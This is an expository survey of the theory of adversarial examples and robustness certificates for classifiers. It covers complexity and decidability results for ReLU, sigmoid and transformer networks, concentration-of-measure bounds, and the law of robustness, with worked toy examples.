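# Theoretical limits on finding adversarial examples and certifying robustness

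## What do an adversarial example and a robustness certificate each claim?

A classifier is a program that gives every input one label from a fixed list, such as "dog" or "cat" for a photograph. An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that the classifier labels differently from the original, though a person often could not tell the two apart. A robustness certificate is a proof that no such input exists within a stated distance of the original. For a given classifier, input and distance, at most one of the two can exist, and much of the theory concerns how hard it is to find out which.

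The term "adversarial example" comes from *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), by Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would produce a wrong label, and found a barely visible one for every network and every sample they studied. Some of the altered images also fooled other networks, including networks trained on entirely different data. Linear classifiers have adversarial examples too, as *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) pointed out, so depth alone is not the cause.

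More than a decade later, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still call robustness even to small, strictly bounded changes "largely unsolved". *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues, preprint, May 2026) reports that altered images mislead commercial systems that answer questions about pictures. The attackers had no access to those systems' internals, so they built the images against public models, using techniques about ten years old. In two groups of tests, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time across six models.

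### What counts as a small change

An adversarial example for a classifier f and an original input x is any x′ in the perturbation set with f(x′) ≠ f(x). The perturbation set contains the altered inputs an attacker may use, usually every x′ whose distance from x is at most ε. The distance depends on a norm, a rule for measuring the size of a change. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate, so every pixel value in an image may change by up to ε independently of the others. The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. A common choice for images is ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

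Both parts of that definition need checking. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) reports that an earlier paper found near-zero robustness for one defence by using changes up to twenty times the permitted size. Attacks that stayed within the bound still found weaknesses, but far fewer. Some of the changes within the 8/255 bound also misled human viewers. The norm is only a proxy for whether two images look the same, and it can be wrong in either direction. Rando and colleagues describe robustness inside such a ball as necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. They see no comparable set for language models, because a harmful output is unwelcome whatever the input was.

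A classifier f is locally robust at an input x if f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the perturbation set around x. The label can still be wrong. For example, a network that labels a picture of a dog as a cat under every allowed perturbation is locally robust at that picture. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that also have a certificate at a stated radius.

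Local robustness at one input also doesn't imply local robustness at another. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Proving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, identify this as a main drawback of the local definition. They consider a global version, which requires the network's score for each label to differ by less than a set amount between any two nearby points in a region. It doesn't require equal labels, because nearby points on opposite sides of a class boundary must have different labels. Checking the global version requires reasoning about two copies of the network at once, with neither input fixed, and is much harder than checking robustness at a single point.

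### A network small enough to check by hand

Most of the exact theory deals with ReLU networks. Their only non-linear operation is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The rest is addition and multiplication by constants. A unit is on when its input is positive and off otherwise, and the activation pattern for a given x is the set of units that are on. The network is linear wherever this pattern stays the same, so it is piecewise linear, though the number of pieces can be enormous.

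Take a network with three inputs that computes

T(x) = |x1 − x2| + |x1 − x3| + |x2 − x3|.

Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), computing the three distances takes six ReLU units, two for each distance. The classifier outputs "spread" when T exceeds 2.5 and "close" otherwise. At the input (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), T is 0, so the output is "close". Each coordinate may change by up to 0.5, so the perturbation set is the cube of points whose coordinates all lie between 0 and 1. Does T exceed 2.5 at any point in this cube?

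No point in the cube can bring T up to 2.5. For any point, the gap between the smallest and middle coordinates plus the gap between the middle and largest equals the gap between the smallest and largest, so T is always twice that last gap. Inside the cube, that gap is at most 1, so T is at most 2. The network reaches this maximum at (1, 0, 0.5), among other points. The input is therefore robust, and this argument is a certificate.

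If each coordinate may move by r instead of 0.5, the maximum of T is 4r by the same reasoning. Adversarial examples exist once r exceeds 0.625. At r = 0.65, the point (1.15, −0.15, 0.5) gives T = 2.6, and the classifier switches to "spread".

### "There is" and "for every"

An attack is an algorithm that searches for an adversarial example, which is an x′ in the perturbation set with f(x′) ≠ f(x). A certificate establishes that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in the set. The claim that an adversarial example exists is the exact negation of what a certificate establishes, and verifiers use this. The verifier that Katz and colleagues use negates the property it is meant to prove and looks for a solution. Any solution is an adversarial example, and a proof that none exists is a certificate.

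However, confirming an adversarial example takes much less evidence than confirming that there are none. We can confirm that (1.15, −0.15, 0.5) is an adversarial example at r = 0.65 by measuring its distance from the original and running the network once. Confirming that the smaller cube contains none requires an argument that covers infinitely many points, so running the network on any finite number of them is not enough. For T, a short argument about sorting three numbers was enough, but such an argument is seldom available for a trained network with millions of weights.

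A verifier is an algorithm that tries to produce either an adversarial example or a certificate. *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) allows it three answers: the property holds, the property fails, or unknown. A verifier is sound if it never declares a non-robust input robust, and complete if it always reaches a definite answer, given enough time. A program that answers "unknown" to everything is therefore sound. A more useful verifier might bound the three distances in T one at a time. Each is at most 1 in the cube, so T is at most 3. This bound is correct, but it is above 2.5, so the verifier must answer "unknown" even though the input is robust. *FAME* (2026) explains that approximate verifiers in general are incomplete for this reason. Their bounds enclose the true values, but sometimes too loosely to prove a true property. Szegedy and colleagues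 had earlier found a similar limit when they computed bounds on how much each layer of a network could magnify a change in its input. They noted that small bounds rule out adversarial examples, but large bounds do not show that any exist.

The word "complete" is used in different ways. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) defines a verifier as complete if it answers "true" whenever the property is true. For a sound verifier that always halts, this is nearly equivalent to always deciding whether the input is robust, because any answer other than "true" means that it is not. But an unsound verifier can also meet this definition. A program that runs an attack and reports "robust" whenever the attack finds nothing is complete, because the attack cannot find adversarial examples where none exist. The program also reports "robust" when adversarial examples exist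 and the attack misses them.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

An attack is exact if it finds an adversarial example whenever one exists, and heuristic otherwise. If an exact attack fails, that proves there is no adversarial example to find. Szegedy and colleagues described the exact search as hard and used an approximation, and the attacks that researchers run on large networks today are also heuristic. These attacks typically follow the gradient, the direction in which the network's output changes fastest, and stop after some number of steps.

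At r = 0.65, T has an adversarial example, but a search can easily miss it. A gradient attack that starts exactly at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) never moves, because all six ReLU units are at 0, where most software sets the slope to 0. Random guessing is not much better. T is above 2.5 in only about 0.4% of the enlarged cube, so a hundred random points will all miss with a probability of about 65%. Starting the gradient attack from a random point fixes the problem in this case, but we can tell only because we already know that an adversarial example exists.

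Random trials can mislead in real networks as well. In the 2013 experiments on handwritten digits, the classifiers still labeled about half the digits correctly when random noise made them hardly readable. Adversarial changes roughly a sixteenth as large caused the classifiers to mislabel the digits every time.

An attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly throughout their perturbation sets, as *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) points out. Suppose a classifier gets 90 of 100 images right and an attack breaks 30 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 60%, and a stronger attack may lower the figure. If a sound verifier certifies 25 of the remaining 60 images, robust accuracy is at least 25%. Whether the classifier is robust on the other 35 is unknown. Early papers on defences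 tended to report the upper bound as though it were the robust accuracy itself, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) observed that other researchers quickly showed most of the proposed defences to be incorrect.

### How hard a question can be

A yes-or-no problem is decidable if some algorithm answers every instance correctly in finite time. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives an example of a decidable problem and an undecidable one. An algorithm can decide whether any statement about the real numbers is true if the statement uses only addition, comparison and logical terms. No algorithm can do this for all statements about the whole numbers that use both addition and multiplication.

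The class P contains the decidable problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which theorists call "fast", meaning that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Linear programming, the problem of finding the largest value of a linear function under linear constraints, is in P. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022) cites Karmarkar's 1984 algorithm for this. Finding the maximum of T among points with x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3 is a linear program, because T equals 2(x1 − x3) at those points.

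One logical formula, taken from Bollig's notes with the letters changed, will illustrate the remaining classes:

(A or B or C) and (not A or B or not C) and (not B or C or D).

- NP contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check quickly. Can the formula be true? Yes: make B and C true, and all three brackets hold. Finding such values may take long when a formula has thousands of letters, but checking them does not.
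- coNP contains the problems whose no-answers have such proofs. Is the formula true whatever values the letters take? No: make A, B and C false, and the first bracket fails.
- Σ2P, the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, contains problems of the form "is there a choice such that for every reply the condition holds?" Can one fix B and C so that the formula is true whatever A and D turn out to be? Yes, by making both true. In general, though, somebody who proposes a choice has not yet given a quick proof, since the checker still faces a "for every".

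Questions about robustness have these same forms. Whether an adversarial example exists is a "there is" question, and whether an input is robust is a "for every" question. Whether some setting of a network's weights makes it robust is a "there is" question with a "for every" question inside it. In *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, Marro and Lombardi (2023) prove that, for ReLU networks with fixed-precision inputs, deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete, and deciding whether an input is robust is therefore coNP-complete. A complete problem is one of the hardest in its class, in the sense that a fast algorithm for it would yield a fast algorithm for every other problem in the class. "Complete" has a different meaning when it describes a verifier.

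All such results rest on the conjectures that P differs from NP or that Σ2P is harder than either. Most specialists believe both, but nobody has proved them. The results also describe only the worst case. A class with very hard instances can also contain many easy ones, as the few lines that settled T suggest. If NP and coNP differ, as specialists also expect, then some robust inputs have no short certificate, in any format, that a computer could check quickly.

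### Four different limits

"Robustness is impossible" can mean at least four things.

For some tasks, no robust classifier exists. Suppose inputs are points on a line, the correct label at 0 is red, the correct label at 0.6 is blue, and an attacker may move a point by up to 0.4. The attacker can then move either point to 0.3. Whatever label a classifier gives 0.3, it is either wrong or non-robust at one of the two original points. Only a smaller perturbation set or a different task would help, regardless of computing power.

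A theoretical limit on certifying robustness can mean that no algorithm correctly decides, for every classifier of a given kind, whether it is robust. Many of these classifiers may still be robust, and people may prove some of them robust one at a time. The problem may become decidable for a narrower kind of classifier.

A weaker claim is that correct algorithms exist, but every one of them is slow on some instances. Proofs of this claim usually assume that P and NP differ. Such a theorem does not establish whether the networks people actually train are among the slow instances.

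Finally, fast algorithms may give weak answers. The verifier that bounded T by 3 was fast and its bound was correct, but the bound was too loose to certify a robust input. Limits of this kind are about how much a given method, or any fast method, must leave undecided.

The long record of broken defences is compatible with all four, so it cannot by itself show which one is responsible. Marro and Lombardi attribute the record to computational difficulty, because making a network robust is harder in the worst case than attacking it. That may well be part of the explanation, but they state explicitly that the theorem covers only the worst case. Defences would also have kept failing if no accurate and robust classifier existed for the images and distances in question.

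## Must every classifier have adversarial examples?

For some kinds of data, every classifier that makes any errors must have adversarial examples. On such data, a classifier that is wrong on one input in a hundred has an error within a short distance of almost every input. The cause is concentration of measure, a property of many high-dimensional spaces. In these spaces, if a set has even a modest share of the probability, nearly everything else lies close to it. Measurements so far suggest that photographs mostly don't behave this way.

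### Why a few errors are close to almost everything

Suppose each input is a list of d numbers, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Suppose also that a classifier is wrong exactly when the first number is below −2.33, which happens about 1% of the time. An attacker who can move an input by a straight-line distance of up to r can cause an error on any input whose first number is below −2.33 + r. When r = 2.33, this includes every input whose first number is negative, which is half of all inputs.

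Other classifiers make their errors in regions of other shapes, but this doesn't help them. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the main tool of Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, implies that a flat-sided region like this one is the best case for the defender. If a classifier errs on a set of probability μ, whatever its shape, the points within distance r of that set have probability at least

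Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + r).

With μ = 0.01, at least half of all inputs lie within about 2.33 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances do not depend on the dimension d, but a typical input has length about √d. For a 32 × 32 colour image, d is 3,072 and the typical length is about 55, so a change of 2.33 is about 4% of the input's length.

As accuracy improves, the distance from a typical input to the nearest error grows only slowly. At an error rate of one in a million, half of all inputs still lie within 4.75 of an error. That is roughly double the distance at an error rate of 1%, although errors are ten thousand times rarer.

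### An experiment with two spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested this on data whose geometry they knew exactly. Their inputs lie on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier must tell which sphere a point is on. A simple rule does this perfectly by checking whether the point's distance from the center is above or below 1.15.

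They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million new ones. They then ran a gradient attack that kept each point on its own sphere, so that the correct label could not change. The attack found errors at a mean distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

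For this dataset, Gilmer and colleagues prove that the mean distance to the nearest error is at most about Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the dimension and μ is the error rate on the inner sphere. This bound is 0.10 for an error rate of 1% and 0.23 for an error rate of one in ten million. They trained 60 networks, using three architectures and five training set sizes. Wherever they could measure the error rate, the mean distance was close to the bound, so the networks were about as robust as possible given their error rates.

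However, the errors were avoidable. A simpler network with squaring units in place of ReLUs makes no errors if 500 coefficients all fall within a certain range. Training reached this solution with an unlimited supply of new points, but with a million points, most of the coefficients ended up outside the range, even though the estimated error rate was far below one in a billion. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that a different method gets a near-perfect classifier from a modest sample. The method uses the fact that two random points on a sphere of radius r are nearly always about 1.41r apart.

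### A changed label or a wrong label

Theorems in this area use different definitions of an adversarial example. Fawzi and colleagues count any perturbation that changes the classifier's label. Gilmer and colleagues require the classifier's label for the perturbed input to differ from that input's true label.

The choice of definition matters near class boundaries. Suppose the correct label for the bell-curve inputs is the sign of the first number, and the classifier computes exactly that. It is never wrong, so it has no adversarial examples under the wrong-label definition. But 98% of inputs lie within 2.33 of an input with the other label, so they have adversarial examples under the changed-label definition, even though the classifier is right to change its answer each time.

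*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) proves the most general theorem for wrong labels. Let α(b) be the largest share of inputs that can lie farther than distance b from a set containing at least half of the probability. If a classifier's error rate exceeds α(b), more than half of all inputs lie within distance b of a misclassified input.

To prove it, suppose that at least half of the inputs are farther than b from every error. By the definition of α, all but at most a share α(b) of inputs lie within b of that half. The errors make up a share larger than α(b), so at least one of them lies within b of that half, which is a contradiction. More than half of the inputs therefore lie within b of an error. By the same definition, all but at most a share α(b₂) of inputs lie within b + b₂ of an error.

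This argument works in any space where α shrinks quickly. If typical distances are scaled to about 1, α(b) is at most k₁exp(−k₂b²n), for fixed constants k₁ and k₂, in many standard examples, including uniform distributions on spheres and cubes. For a fixed error rate, the necessary change then shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Mahloujifar and colleagues also prove a version for changed labels.

### What the theorems assume about images

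Pixel values are neither independent nor normally distributed, so two other theorems start from weaker assumptions. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) allows each class to have any bounded density on the cube of images with pixel values from 0 to 1. It uses a third definition, which counts x′ as adversarial if its label differs from the true class of x. All three definitions agree when the classifier labels x correctly and no allowed change alters the true class.

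Their bound concerns any class c to which the classifier assigns at most half of the cube. Let U be the highest density of that class, where a uniform spread has density 1. A random member of the class is misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

1 − U·exp(−2πε²)/(2πε).

If U = 1, the bound is over 99.9% at ε = 1, in a cube whose diagonal is 55 for 3,072 pixel values. But real classes are far from uniform. If every pixel value in a class stays within half of its range, U is at least 2 to the power 3,072, and the bound is below zero until ε reaches about 18. By comparison, a change of 8/255 in every pixel value has an ℓ2 length of only 1.7. For the ℓ∞ norm, the bound in this form is below zero at ε = 8/255 even when U = 1. Shafahi and colleagues note that some sets in the cube nearly attain the ℓ∞ bound, so a better proof could improve it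 only slightly.

High dimension alone also does not cause adversarial examples. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST images of handwritten digits by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. They prove that the best achievable robustness grows in proportion to the length of the images. They conclude that it is "ill-posed" to ask whether adversarial examples are inevitable, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

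Fawzi and colleagues assume instead that the images come from a smooth generator, a function that turns d numbers drawn from a bell curve into a picture and never magnifies a distance by more than a factor of L. If no label covers more than half of the images, over 80% of images lie within 2L of an image with another label. When they scale the images to have the same average length as the lists of d numbers, about √d, a change of 2L is small compared with a typical image if d is large and L is much less than √d. The 80% result holds for every way of labelling the images, including a person's. So if small changes don't fool people, natural images cannot come from a generator that is both very smooth and very high-dimensional.

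Fawzi and colleagues also calculated the limit for a generator they had trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. For a quarter of the images, any classifier's label must be changeable by altering the image by at most 10% of a typical image's length. For a network trained to resist attacks, 0.2% was enough. Practical classifiers were therefore at least fifty times less robust than the theorem allows.

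### Measurements on real images

Gilmer and colleagues found a similar gap on MNIST. They constructed a hypothetical error region that contained 1% of the images, and the mean distance from an image to this region was 6.59. An ordinary network erred on 0.7% of images, but the mean distance to its nearest error was 1.3. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) introduced a general method for estimating concentration from samples and found that, in most settings, the best robust models were far from the limit implied by the estimated concentration.

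*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) found a small error region that only 6.3% of CIFAR-10 images can reach within the usual ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, compared with 18.1% for the earlier method. Concentration therefore doesn't force the attacked error rate above about 6.3%, and the paper concludes that it is "not an important factor" in the vulnerability of existing classifiers. But the region was found by searching over possible sets, and nobody has shown that a classifier can learn to make errors only there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) considers the estimate too optimistic for a related reason. It adds the condition that errors fall on images whose labels people also find uncertain, which can only raise the unavoidable error.

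No direct measurement from 2025 or 2026 seems to have replaced these. Recent work has instead extended the theory. For example, the 2025 preprint *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* extends it to convolutional networks with random weights.

Another way to test the data is to measure how far apart the classes are. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports these distances in the ℓ∞ norm for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and a subset of ImageNet, which has larger photographs.

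| Dataset | Usual attack radius | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.224 |

Every distance in the last column is more than twice the attack radius, and so are the distances within the training sets once a few duplicates and very noisy images are removed. Whenever classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that gives each input the label of the nearest class is perfectly accurate and robust at radius r. An input moved by at most r is still within r of its own class and at least r from every other.

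That theorem covers all the images a class could contain, but the table covers only samples, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge. The spheres show how much this difference can matter. If the inner sphere were cut in half to make two classes, the classes would touch, so no classifier could be both perfect and robust near the cut. Yet in a sample of 10,000 points, no two would be closer than about 1.25, and the classes would look well separated. The table is therefore good evidence about the benchmark images but weaker evidence about photographs in general.

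*Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) shows more generally that a robust classifier can exist only if the data are concentrated on small parts of the input space, and that a stronger version of this condition guarantees that one exists. "Concentrated" here means that the data occupy little volume, which leaves room between the classes. This is nearly the opposite of concentration of measure. The paper constructs a provably robust classifier for data near low-dimensional flat surfaces, but real images may not have that structure.

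### How many parameters does a smooth fit need?

A small network may be unable to represent a robust classifier even where one exists. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most a function's output can change per unit of distance between inputs. If a classifier switches labels when its score crosses 0, and the score at x is 1, no change to x smaller than 1/L can switch the label, so a small L gives a certificate of robustness.

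Their theorem concerns functions with p adjustable parameters, fitted to n training points in d dimensions. If such a function fits the labels more closely than the noise in them would allow an honest predictor to, then, up to logarithmic factors and for a fixed margin below the noise, L is at least of the order of

√(nd/p).

With about n parameters, enough for an ordinary fit, L must be of order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters.

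The proof again uses concentration. In a concentrated space, a function with a small L stays close to its average almost everywhere, so it is unlikely to match random labels of +1 and −1. The probability that one fixed function matches all n labels is at most about exp(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters behaves like roughly exp(p) functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about nd/L². For points spread uniformly over a sphere, Bubeck and Sellke also show that n(d + 1) parameters are enough, so the bound is nearly the best possible.

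The theorem assumes noisy labels, parameters of limited size, and inputs from a concentrated distribution or a mixture of them. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) drops the assumption about the input distribution and gets a weaker bound of order √(n/p) for neural networks on any bounded data. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, a 2026 preprint, extends the law to functions with several outputs and to training points that depend on one another. *Does Order Matter*, another 2026 preprint, connects the law to robustness on new inputs and cites a generalisation to common classification losses.

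L is the function's steepest slope anywhere, so a large L doesn't imply an adversarial example near a typical image. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a function can fit the data while its average squared slope is exponentially small. The theorem's conclusion also doesn't follow if training stops once the error reaches the noise level. Bubeck and Sellke leave open how training error and smoothness relate to robustness on new inputs, and they expect but do not prove a version for the ℓ∞ norm.

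They also give what they call a "highly speculative" estimate for ImageNet, which has 14 million images. They guess that its effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of pixel values, in which case a robust model would need at least 10 to 100 billion parameters. The networks that researchers were training for robustness on ImageNet in 2021 had 0.1 to 1 billion. Even if the guess is right, the estimate is only a minimum size, and a network that large could still have adversarial examples at every image.

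## Is there an algorithm that decides robustness at all?

Even where a robust classifier exists, someone must still check whether a particular network is robust at a particular input. For ReLU networks, an algorithm can always decide this in finite time. For networks with smooth units such as the sigmoid, nobody knows whether an exact algorithm exists, but an algorithm that tolerates a small error does. For transformers that read texts of unlimited length, and for computer programs in general, no algorithm is correct on every instance. Robustness is decidable for deployed models because they have a maximum input length and store each number in a fixed number of bits.

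### ReLU networks

A ReLU network with k units has at most 2ᵏ activation patterns, so an algorithm can check them one at a time. Within one pattern, every network score is a linear function of x. The pattern imposes k linear conditions on x, because the input to each unit must be at least 0 if the unit is on and at most 0 if it is off. An ℓ∞ perturbation set adds a lower and an upper limit for each coordinate of x.

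Under these conditions, maximizing the difference between another label's score and the original label's score is a linear program. The algorithm solves one for each pattern, or one for each pattern and alternative label if there are more than two labels. Every point in the perturbation set has some pattern, so the algorithm covers the whole set. If any of the maximums is positive, the point that attains it is an adversarial example. Otherwise the input is robust, unless a maximum is zero and the classifier's rule for ties picks the other label.

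The example network T, which adds up the three distances between its inputs, has six units and therefore 64 patterns. In eight of them, exactly one of the two units for each distance is on. Six of these correspond to the possible orders of the coordinates, and the linear program for each gives a maximum of 2 in the original cube. The other two require a cycle such as x1 ≥ x2 ≥ x3 ≥ x1, which forces all three coordinates to be equal, so T is 0. The remaining 56 patterns force at least two coordinates to be equal, and T still doesn't exceed 2. The algorithm therefore certifies the input without needing the shortcut about sorting.

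The answers are also exact, because the solution of each linear program consists of fractions if the weights are fractions. The algorithm therefore certifies the input even at the borderline radius of 0.625, where the maximum of T equals the threshold.

Bollig proves decidability by a different method that covers more properties. He writes real numbers as infinite strings of digits and builds an automaton, a machine with finitely many states, that accepts exactly the strings whose numbers satisfy a given statement. This works for any statement in linear arithmetic, with "there is" and "for every" in any order, so it also covers global robustness, which compares two inputs that can both vary. Neither method is fast in general, since each additional unit can double the number of patterns.

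### Sigmoid and tanh networks

The sigmoid, σ(z) = exp(z)/(exp(z) + 1), rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and the similar tanh function rises from −1 to 1. Neither has linear pieces, so going through activation patterns doesn't help. Whether an algorithm can decide robustness for networks that use these functions depends on which statements about the real numbers an algorithm can decide.

The logician Alfred Tarski proved that an algorithm can decide all statements about real numbers built from addition, multiplication and comparison. Robustness is therefore decidable for ReLU networks with ℓ2 perturbation sets and for networks with squaring units, such as the one that separated the two spheres. In the 1950s, Tarski asked whether an algorithm still exists if the statements may also use the exponential function. That question is still open, according to Bollig's 2026 notes. If the statements may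 also use the sine function, no algorithm exists.

Isac, Zohar and colleagues (2023), in *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem*, prove that an algorithm can verify every network with any mix of sigmoid, tanh, ReLU and NLReLU units if and only if Tarski's problem is decidable. Verifying a network here means deciding whether some input and its output together satisfy a given combination of linear conditions. NLReLU is a less common unit that computes ln(ReLU(z) + 1).

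An algorithm for Tarski's problem would also decide whether a network is robust, because one can rewrite the network as a statement about exponentials. For example, the sigmoid y = σ(x) becomes (exp(x) + 1)·y = exp(x).

The converse takes more work, because a network can only add, multiply by constants and apply its units. Isac and colleagues build the missing operations out of the units. For x between 0 and 1,

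σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + NLReLU(x) = ln x,

where σ⁻¹(x) is the number whose sigmoid is x. At x = 0.5, the three terms are 0, −1.10 and 0.41, which add up to −0.69, the logarithm of 0.5. Logarithms then give multiplication, since ln(ab) = ln a + ln b, and they also give exponentials. But a verifier only answers "there is" questions, while Tarski's problem allows any mixture of "there is" and "for every". A theorem of Macintyre and Wilkie closes this gap by reducing Tarski's problem to "there is" statements about the function exp(1/(1 + x²)).

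Isac and colleagues acknowledge that their proof of the converse depends on NLReLU. For networks with only sigmoid, tanh and ReLU units, they have proved only that verification is decidable if Tarski's problem is. Their construction also lets inputs range over all real numbers and imposes constraints that relate inputs to outputs, so it doesn't show that checking a small box around one input is as hard as Tarski's problem.

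There is some reason to expect that sigmoid networks are decidable. *Verisig* (Ivanov, Weimer and colleagues, 2018) points out that this follows from Schanuel's conjecture, an unproved statement in number theory about how independent numbers are from their exponentials. A proof that sigmoid networks are undecidable would therefore refute the conjecture. *Verisig* also has a theorem for networks with one hidden layer that doesn't need the conjecture, but it requires the exponentials of the biases (the constants that units add to their inputs) and of the suitably scaled limits on each input to be rational. The exponential of a rational number other than 0 is irrational, so the theorem leaves out nearly every network whose biases a computer stores as ordinary fractions. Training leads to the same theory, since *Complexity of Neural Network Training and ETR* (2023) proves that training networks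 with sigmoid units is as hard as deciding "there is" statements with exponentials.

### Allowing a small error

The only obstacle to deciding local robustness is an exact tie between labels. Even for a sigmoid network, an algorithm can calculate a rival label's largest lead anywhere in a closed box of inputs to any precision. If that lead is not exactly 0, the algorithm eventually determines whether it is positive or negative. If it is exactly 0, the algorithm finds that it lies between −0.001 and 0.001, then between −0.0001 and 0.0001, and never finishes. ReLU networks avoid this problem because linear programs can be solved exactly.

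One way around this problem is to accept either answer when a case is nearly a tie. *Delta-Complete Decision Procedures for Satisfiability over the Reals* (2012) formalizes this by loosening every condition in a "there is" statement by a positive fraction δ. The algorithm must then return either that the original statement is false or that the loosened statement is true. When both are correct, it may return either.

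The paper proves that this problem is decidable for every δ above 0, provided that the variables have upper and lower limits and the functions are computable. *Delta-Complete Analysis for Bounded Reachability of Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that a function is computable if a computer can simulate it numerically to any precision. Exponentials, logarithms and sines all qualify. In the proof, the algorithm calculates how close two points must be for such a function to change by no more than a given amount between them. It uses this distance to set the spacing of a grid of points, then evaluates every function at the grid points with an error of at most δ/8.

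For robustness, the statement is "there is a point in the perturbation set where a rival label is ahead". If the algorithm finds this false, the input is robust and the algorithm certifies it. If it finds the loosened statement true, a rival is ahead or less than δ behind at some point, which may or may not be an adversarial example. The method is therefore sound, and it certifies every input that is robust by a margin of more than δ.

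For example, when each coordinate of T may move by 0.62, the maximum of T is 2.48, which is 0.02 below the threshold. The algorithm must certify the input if δ = 0.01, but may return either answer if δ = 0.05. Reducing δ narrows the band of cases where either answer is allowed, but does not eliminate it.

Ivanov and colleagues note that this applies to sigmoid networks of any depth. The tolerance also makes the problem much easier. With both exponentials and sines, the exact problem is undecidable, but *Delta-Decidability over the Reals* (2012) shows that the tolerant version is NP-complete for "there is" statements with bounded variables. For practical purposes, then, algorithms can still decide robustness for networks with smooth units, since hardly anyone would call a classifier robust if its answer depended on an exact tie.

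### Transformers that read texts of any length

A transformer processes a text as a sequence of symbols. In each layer, a step called attention scores every position in the text for each position, then averages their contents, with larger weights for higher scores. A position encoding adds information about where each symbol is in the sequence. An encoder is a transformer that classifies a whole text with a single answer, such as "accept" or "reject".

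If an attacker may only replace a few symbols in a given text, the perturbation set is finite, and an algorithm can decide robustness by running the encoder on every member. If the attacker may write texts of any length, the set is infinite and this check may never finish. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024), in *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, study whether an encoder accepts at least one text. If a filter rejects a given message and the perturbation set contains all texts, an adversarial example exists exactly when the filter accepts at least one text. More specific questions have the same form, such as whether a spam filter ever accepts a message that contains every word on a given list.

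No algorithm can answer this question for every encoder in a certain class. The proof uses a tiling puzzle with a finite set of tiles and rules about which tiles may be next to each other in a row and which may be above each other in a column. A player must fill a triangle of any number of rows, with one tile in the top row, two in the next, and so on, starting with a given tile and ending with another. No algorithm can tell for every set of tiles whether this is possible, because tiles can simulate a computer. Each row represents the computer's memory at one step, the rules allow only correct steps, and the final tile can appear only if the program stops.

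For any such puzzle, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange build an encoder that accepts exactly the correct solutions, written out row by row as a text. The encoder has four layers:

- Two layers work out the row and column of every tile from its position in the text.
- A third layer checks the rules. Attention lets each tile look at the tile before it, the tile after it and the tile in the same column of the next row. Numbering the rows from 0, a tile in row i finds that last neighbour exactly i + 1 places further on.
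- A fourth layer collects the results at the last position, where the encoder gives its answer.

The encoder accepts at least one text exactly when the puzzle has a solution. An algorithm that could decide whether any given encoder accepts anything could therefore decide whether any given puzzle has a solution, which no algorithm can do.

This construction relies on two idealisations. The position encoding must supply, for position i, both the number i and the sum of all whole numbers up to i. The attention must be "hardmax", which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring position and divides it equally if several tie. Practical transformers use softmax, which gives every position some weight, and Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange left open whether their result holds for softmax. They did show that it holds without unlimited precision, even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of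 the text's length.

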